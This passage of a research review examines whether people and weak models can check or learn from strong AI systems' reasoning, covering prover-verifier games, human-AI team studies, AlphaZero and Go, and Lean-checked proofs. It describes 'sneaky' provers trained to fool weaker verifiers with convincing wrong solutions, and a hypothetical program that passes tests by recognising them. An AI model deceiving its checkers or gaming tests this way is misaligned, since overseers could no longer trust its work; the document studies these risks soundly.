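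For the reward, let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch of solutions to the same problem:

- reward = s, if s is positive and the solution fits the role
- reward = −s, if s is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- reward = −1, if s is zero or negative

A helpful prover gets a reward of 0.8 for a correct solution with a score of s = 0.8, and −0.8 for an incorrect solution with the same score. It gets −1 for a correct solution with s = −0.1, which is less than it gets for the convincing mistake. The reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky provers then developed different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of finding the errors.

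Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, while the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier and made subtler mistakes. The process worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computation. The solutions degenerated into filler when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and they were highly accurate but hard to read when the two models were the same size. The researchers say that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures.

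OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a model trained to write for the verifier gained half as much accuracy as the same model did when the reward depended only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

### What the human judges could check

Kirchner and colleagues also asked whether solutions written for a small model are easier for people to judge. They gave 75 paid judges 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The judges saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model and did not learn whether their decisions were right. After excluding four judges who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

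The comparison most relevant to RLVR is between the strong model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, without the game, using an automatic check of the final answer. People judged the original model's solutions reliably but became slower and less accurate as the model's training continued. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. The decline was greatest for problems that the model solved only some of the time, where a supervisor's judgement matters most.

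With the game, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover was much more accurate than the original.

This is direct evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make solutions harder for people to check. The same model was compared before and after training, so differences between models can't explain the result. Length may explain part of it, because the trained model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and longer solutions are harder to judge in 45 seconds even if every sentence is clear. Later in training, the text also became largely unintelligible.

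The evidence that people were harder to protect from deliberate deception is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten judges did worse on sneaky solutions from later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result, and the researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

School mathematics is also an easy case for human supervisors. Most adults could solve these problems with enough time, so the test measures how quickly people can check familiar work. It doesn't show whether they could supervise work beyond their ability.

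### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, only to reach correct answers. They then trained a translator, starting from the same original model, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen verifier would accept it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and was given the correct one so that it could avoid it.

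The solver scored 57.0% on school mathematics, and its translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single prover trained in a version of the original game scored 22.3%. Separating the two jobs almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kirchner and colleagues' own prover lost much less, reaching 60% rather than 80% by Kim and Lee's account. Kim and Lee also note that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

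The translator creates its own problem because it has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was for about 43% of the test problems. In Kim and Lee's theoretical game, a translator given a wrong answer has the same goal as the sneaky one, to make that answer convincing. In training, they countered this by making the reward negative when a wrong answer came with an unusually convincing translation. This requires knowing the correct answer, which a real supervisor would often not have.

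Like the explanations that Cetin and colleagues' teachers wrote, a translation doesn't reveal how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee require only that the translation's final answer match the solver's. They found that translations were generally shorter and better structured than the original solutions, but did not test the translations with people.

### Does illegible reasoning make supervision harder?

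The best evidence that the question bears on weak-to-strong supervision comes from the human judges and from Roytburg and colleagues' finding that weak monitors were better at checking mathematical traces with high transfer utility. Both fit the explanation that a weak supervisor can verify steps it couldn't have found, but only if the solution states them clearly.

The evidence from monitors is only correlational, though, and the correlation disappeared on graduate science questions, where the monitors performed close to chance. The sneaky provers also show that a model can learn to produce wrong solutions that look right to a weaker model.

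Many kinds of supervision don't require the supervisor to use the strong model's reasoning. Burns and colleagues' small models labelled problems, Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered those labels without using the strong model's output, and an answer key works equally well whatever the trace looks like. A program that checks proofs or runs tests can mark a solution correctly even if the solution is hard to follow. Illegible reasoning matters for judging correctness mainly when no such check exists and the supervisor can evaluate individual steps but couldn't have produced the whole solution.

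A supervisor may also want to know how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model writes a program that passes every test because it recognizes the tests and returns the expected values. The checker would give it full marks, but the trace might reveal the trick. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report by the UK AI Security Institute, lists written reasoning among the main things overseers can examine, alongside a model's actions, internal activations and messages to other systems. After interviewing 25 experts and reviewing the literature, the institute concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode and that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to replace them. It warns that future models may reason entirely in their internal states, though the experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. Losing written reasoning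 would matter even for tasks with perfect answer keys.

To test whether legibility affects supervision of correctness, an experiment would have to change how readable the solutions are without changing their content. Researchers could take one strong model's solutions and have a fixed rewriting model produce two versions for the supervisor, one that spells out each step and one that is compressed. Both would keep the same method, errors and final answer. The researchers would confirm with a separate test that the weak supervisor could continue the clear version more often. Using one model's solutions would be better than comparing a senior from tandem RLVR with one from ordinary GRPO, because those two would make different mistakes.

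The supervisor's judgements would then serve as the reward for training identical copies of the strong model on problems whose answers the researchers know but the supervisor doesn't. One copy would learn from judgements of clear solutions, another from judgements of compressed ones, and a third from judgements of the final answer alone. The third copy is essential because Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that a strong model may improve for reasons unrelated to what its supervisor reads. The researchers would score every copy against the true answers.

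Suppose the copy trained on clear solutions recovered 65% of the gain available from correct rewards, the copy trained on compressed reasoning recovered 42%, and the copy trained without reasoning recovered 40%. Readable reasoning would have made the supervisor much more useful, and compressed reasoning would have helped little more than no reasoning. If all three recovered about 40%, legibility would not have mattered. If the copy trained on clear solutions did worst, the solutions would have misled the supervisor more often than they helped it. The researchers would need to run the experiment in both mathematics and graduate science, because existing evidence suggests the answer may differ between them.

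## Studies of people who read, work with or learn from strong systems

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, judges checked one model's solutions from before and after reinforcement learning, and they made more mistakes with the later ones. In the main studies of people who get help from a strong system or learn from one, nobody used the same model before and after RLVR, so these studies don't directly test whether people can use the reasoning that RLVR adds. They do show what people gain from strong systems and where the gain disappears, but mostly with models from 2024 or programs that play board games.

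### Which traces people find clear

Jose's legibility scores came from a language model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people instead, and also tested how well the same kinds of trace worked as training data. The questions were about which events in a person's life overlapped in time, and a short list of facts contained the answer. The researchers compared four kinds of trace:

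- DeepSeek-R1's own traces, for questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's trace and answer
- traces from a program that picks out the relevant facts and is always correct

They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces gave lower accuracy than the summaries or explanations.

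For the ratings, 100 people recruited online each read five examples of one kind of trace, so each kind had 25 raters. They used a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement or question | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
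| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People therefore gave the lowest ratings to the traces that usually trained models best, and the highest to the ones that trained them worst. The differences in clarity ratings between R1's traces and each of the other kinds were statistically significant. The ratings for mental demand are less reliable, because the paper's tests found no significant difference between R1's traces and the summaries or explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the large gap in the ratings. R1's clarity scores were above the middle of the scale, so most readers evidently got something from its traces.

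The raters only gave opinions and did not have to answer a question, finish a solution or find a mistake. The tasks were easy enough that most adults could have answered them from the facts alone. Length probably affected the ratings too, since R1 tends to be wordy and the summaries were short. Because every trace either came from R1 or was unrelated to it, the ratings don't show whether reinforcement learning made R1 harder to read.

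The summaries and explanations show that a cheaper model can turn R1's reasoning into a form people find much clearer. The clearer versions were worse training data in this experiment, whereas Cetin and colleagues' explanations trained students at least as well as R1's tidied traces. Cetin and colleagues had rewarded their teacher for helping a student model, and GPT-4o-mini had no such training. A trace can probably be both clear to people and good training data, but neither quality is evidence of the other.

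### Answering questions with a model's help

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann note that the difference between the two models shrank when people used them. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano's results barely depended on which strong model they paired it with.

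Riedl and Weidmann also asked whether the people who do best alone are the ones who do best with AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann modelled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. Two people might both have a solo ability of 0, but collaborative abilities of 0.5 and 1.5. On a question of difficulty 0, each would succeed 50% of the time alone, but with AI the first would succeed 62% of the time and the second 82%.

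*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews the results and reports that a statistical model with two abilities predicted people's answers better than a model with only one, by about five standard errors. The two models would have predicted equally well if the abilities were the same. People who were good at working out what others know and think, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but not alone. According to the review, someone with a theory-of-mind score of zero would get no benefit from AI, but that estimate is uncertain enough to include a large benefit or a large loss.

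Much of the uplift could come from copying. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and everyone copies its answers. Someone who would have scored 30% alone gains 50 points, and someone who would have scored 70% gains 10. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with lower ability gained most, but copying would produce this pattern even if nobody understood the model's reasoning.

Questions that the AI couldn't solve alone are a better test, because copying its answers doesn't help. People still improved on these questions, by 0.80 on the statistical model's scale. If that scale is the usual one, shown in the formula above, a person with a 40% chance of answering correctly alone would have a 60% chance with AI. People who gained more on the questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on the ones it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80). Both results suggest that people used some of what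 the AI wrote and did not simply accept its answers. Part of the gain may instead come from better prompting, because an AI that fails a question alone may succeed when a person words it differently.

*ChatBench* collected 7,336 conversations in which people answered 396 test questions with one of two models. Here too, a model's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

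### Medical decisions

People in these experiments started with a complete, written question, whereas patients have to decide for themselves what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 1,298 British adults each read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms described. They chose a course of action on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups had to consult a language model, while a control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

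The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The compatibility gap was therefore at least 60 points, compared with the 3 points that Jiao and colleagues measured between a model and its own base version. The uplift was negative, because the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a model. If participants with a model succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time. Participants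 with a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Most of the gap arose in two places. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

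Another 34 points or more disappeared after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Like users of a model that scores well at pass@k, they had been shown a correct answer but couldn't tell which one it was.

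The trial took place between August and October 2024, and none of the three models was a reasoning model trained with RLVR. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. RLVR could help if it made a model better at noticing missing information and asking for it. But a higher solo score wouldn't help much by itself, since the models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario.

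Different baselines partly explain why Riedl and Weidmann found a large uplift and Bean and colleagues did not. Riedl and Weidmann's comparison condition had no AI, whereas Bean and colleagues' control group could search the internet. Participants in the medical trial also had to turn a page of details, some irrelevant, into a useful message.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, told to act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their success in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success at naming conditions in it. This suggests that experiments that use weak models in place of people may make communication look easier than it is for real people. Burns and colleagues used small models to represent human supervisors, and Roytburg and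 colleagues used them as weak readers, although these models were much less capable than GPT-4o.

### When explanations help

Researchers who study human–AI teams usually say a team has "synergy" only if it beats both of its members, which is a higher standard than uplift over the person alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that synergy depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. But over all the studies, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), combinations did not outperform the better member. Synergy is less likely when a person works with a much stronger model, because the person has to improve work that is already better than their own.

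The meta-analysis found no significant difference between studies with and without explanations. The 2025 paper reanalyzed the evidence and found that teams tended to show positive synergy when people received explanations and also learned whether their decisions had been right. Synergy was negative when people received explanations without this feedback. The paper attributes this to people needing feedback to learn when an AI is reliable. Without feedback, an explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing, as fluent traces may have done for Phi when it accepted wrong answers to graduate science questions. The paper calls its result on feedback tentative, and the studies it compares also differ in other ways.

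The judges in Kirchner and colleagues' study received no feedback on their decisions. People who used one model for months and found out when it had been wrong might become better at checking its solutions.

### What models know about human difficulty

A person can ask a model for an explanation instead of reading its trace. To explain well, the model should know which steps that person will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related ability in 21 models, predicting how hard exam questions are for students. The 4,183 questions came from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models saw each question with its answer and estimated its difficulty, and the researchers compared these estimates with the true difficulty,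 taken from real students' results.

The average rank correlation between the estimates and the true difficulty was only 0.28. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | All four exams | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.31 | 0.52 |
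| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

GPT-5, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4.1, an ordinary one. But QwQ did slightly better overall than Qwen2.5-32B, and Qwen3 did better with its reasoning mode on than off, so reasoning models aren't generally worse at this. In mathematics, where companies use RLVR most, the reasoning version had the lower correlation in all three comparisons, though two of the differences are very small. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of RLVR, because Qwen3 uses the same trained model in both modes and the other pairs differ in more than one way.

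The models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were for students, perhaps partly because many questions hard for people are easy for models. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. The models were also bad at imitating someone who knows less. When Li, Chen and colleagues told them to answer as a weak student would, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy in SAT mathematics fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%.

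A model that can't tell which steps are hard may skip the ones a reader most needs. This could help explain why the short traces of some very accurate models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, helped weak readers so little. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test explanations, though, and a teacher doesn't need good predictions if students ask questions when they get lost. Averaging a model's estimates over several imagined types of student also improved them, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. That suggests GPT-5 has some relevant knowledge that its first estimate doesn't reflect.

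### Learning from a system and learning when to trust it

The uplift described so far doesn't show that people learned anything they could use later without a model. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) distinguishes learning from a system, which improves people's own later decisions, from learning about it, which helps them decide how much weight to give its advice. In the experiment, 288 people predicted house prices with help from statistical models. Some could see the model's rule, while others saw only its predictions.

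People learned most from models with visible rules, especially rules that used only a few factors. But models with hidden or more complicated rules made people less likely to discount good advice. Participants who were weaker at the task did best with a visible rule of moderate complexity. Stronger participants had less to learn from the model and were more inclined to ignore it, so they did best with a hidden rule.

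Legibility therefore helped people learn but could make it harder for them to rely on a good system. A person who only wants accurate predictions might be better off without the explanation. However, house-price models are far simpler than language models, and a rule with a few factors fits on one screen. A reader might be able to see all of a 10,000-word reasoning trace and still learn very little from it.

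### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

The closest human parallel to learning from an RLVR model comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself, with the results of its games as the reward. As in RLVR, the reward didn't encourage it to play in a way that people could understand. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

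AlphaZero writes no explanations, so the researchers worked from its internal activations, the numbers its network computes for each position. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and settles on the most promising one. The researchers compared the activations along this chosen line (z⁺) with those along a line it had rejected (z⁻). They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and solved this problem:

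minimize Σ|v_i|, such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t of the two lines

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. Suppose the network computed only three numbers per position, and at some step these were (3, 5, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 5, 4) on the rejected one. With v = (1, 0, 0), the concept scores 3 on the chosen line and 1 on the rejected one, so it could be part of the reason for AlphaZero's choice. Minimizing the sum of the weights' sizes keeps most weights at zero, so the concept depends on few numbers. A further condition is needed to rule out the solution in which every weight is zero. The researchers also compared the chosen line with alternatives that branched off later, which reduced the chance of picking up noise.

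The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrated it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. In a form of distillation, they trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned much faster from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, and 50 passes through a small set of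 the concept positions could replace 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, including ideas that earlier versions already had, so the figure is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that can't be taught.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers analyzed activations from AlphaZero's games and from games between grandmasters, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from each set of directions:

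novelty = reconstruction error with human games − reconstruction error with AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would have passed the teachability test, and 17 or 18 would have passed both tests.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation and no name for the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it:

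| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster could follow every move but had not seen why the apparently pointless detour mattered, much as a reader can understand every sentence of a solution and miss the few choices it depends on. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving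 none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. Given those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of learning but much weaker than the published standard error implies.

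The study also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities, though they think players this experienced already look for unusual ideas. They describe the result as a proof of concept. A control group that studied equally surprising moves from unrelated concepts would have helped to test both explanations.

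Even so, these players apparently learned from a system far stronger than themselves by studying a handful of examples. They needed a lot of help from the researchers, who had first searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that a weaker player could learn. Unlike beginners, they also had a lifetime of chess knowledge to help them interpret the moves.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players provide a much larger, uncontrolled test. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became available to players in 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to score them:

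decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 48%, the score is 96. The researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to have learned most from the programs.

The quality of moves had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began departing from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues labeled as novel the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. Before the programs appeared, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterward, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so the difference shrank to 0.09. These amounts are small for a single move, but each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves.

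An obvious objection is that the players were copying moves from the programs without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves also rose.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, which makes memorized replies impractical. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well.
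- Players improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's best line, where a memorized sequence would no longer apply.
- The increase in novelty remained after the researchers added 600,000 moves by a program to the earlier records, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as new.

These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorized particular moves, but they don't show how deeply players understood what they learned. Someone might pick up a general habit, such as playing in a certain corner earlier, and apply it successfully in new positions without knowing why it works. The tests also used KataGo to judge moves, so players who had absorbed the programs' preferences would score well even where those preferences were mistaken. Since there was no comparable group of professionals without access to the programs, other changes after 2016 could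 also have contributed to the results.

The players made these gains from programs that offer no reasoning in words. A player can see a program's recommended move, its predicted continuation and its estimate of who is winning, then try a different move and see how the estimate changes. On-policy distillation is similar in that the teacher scores the student's own attempts instead of supplying text to imitate. People can evidently learn a good deal from a strong system without legible reasoning if they already know the subject well and can get quick, graded feedback on their own ideas. Language models can discuss a reader's ideas, but they seldom judge whether an idea is promising as reliably as a Go program does. A proof checker is reliable but only accepts or rejects, so a mathematician studying a machine-found proof can't use the checker to learn how close a failed idea came to working.

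## What mathematicians can do with proofs found by machines

A program can check a proof that no person has read, so mathematicians can be certain that a result is true, and rely on it, before anyone understands why. They can find out afterward how much they can learn from the proof. Several proofs of famous problems from the autumn of 2026 show how little people can understand about why a result is true even when they are certain that it is.

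### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Each step has to follow from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't. The kernel doesn't check whether a person could follow the steps. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) points out, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

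Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defined "prime" to mean "odd", the proof would be trivial, because any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and both terms are odd. Lean would accept the proof, which is valid but proves a different theorem. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though not the proof.

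A successful check also applies only to the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof (described in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone who studies the written proof therefore can't assume that Lean has checked the same argument.

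### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis (1859) concerns the zeta function, which is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1 and extends to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

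On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reprints much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge started from a simplified setting that he understood and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

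One of Claude's steps adapts an argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler number system. The argument relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones. If a mathematician can build such a polynomial with a five-fold zero at every solution of an equation, that equation has at most 100/5 = 20 solutions. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Claude's step uses a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves as the equivalent of one repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or about 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

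A reader can follow that outline without being able to carry out any of the steps, and Alpöge was partly in the same position. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Jiao and colleagues had warned that a pair can succeed without its weaker member understanding what the stronger one wrote. Alpöge, a professional number theorist, was the weaker member here, at least near the end. His guidance may still have been essential. He worked with Claude for months, which Torres contrasts with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

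### Certain within a day

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* (2026), he later said that the figure of 250,000 pages, which many reports gave as the length of a written version, was a joke. He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage", though it compiled.

That was enough for checking. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, answered all four within a day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

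| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real problem? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical |
| Could the proof be exploiting a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

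Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that another independent checker, nanoda, checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran nanoda, which checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the same company as the proof, but this matters little because the checkers determine what passes and anyone can rerun them.

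Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI, was announced on the same day. Brian Conrad of Stanford had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after the draft went online, the mathematician who had posted it added that several readers using AI models had found problems. People could read Masullo's proof, unlike Alpöge's, but only Alpöge's was known to be right.

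Mathematicians can use the result without understanding it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a correct proof would immediately confirm many results that others had proved only by assuming the hypothesis. One example is Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers. If the generalized hypothesis holds, the test can determine whether a number n is prime by trying every base up to 2(ln n)², or about 9,500 bases for a 31-digit number near 10³⁰. That guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and a programmer can rely on it without reading any of Alpöge's files. The practical gain is small because mathematicians already had tests with unconditional guarantees.

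### The 76,000-line version

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two editions of a much shorter proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and the readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it.

ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* (2026), a Chinese report on the new version, describes how Sernau shortened the proof. Volunteers had already tried deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but this could remove only about 8% of the total, and the reduced version never compiled. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions to produce one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that spanned the original files, and repackaged the result. They also replaced some parts of the proof with entirely different arguments.

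At ten seconds per line and eight hours a day, reading 17 million lines would take about 16 years, 300,000 lines about three and a half months, and 76,000 lines less than four weeks. Nobody could understand dense Lean code at that speed, but a person or a small group could now work through the whole proof, which wasn't feasible before. The readable edition also has extensive documentation and a guide, while the original had comments in only one of its roughly 175,000 files.

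The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to read. Similarly, Roytburg and colleagues found that when weak models continued reasoning traces, those from models that wrote very little tended to help them less.

Readers may be able to skip much of the original code. According to ITHome, an analysis found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds the tools, including many established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. An expert who already knows a theory can skip the code that builds it, so experts have far less to read than beginners.

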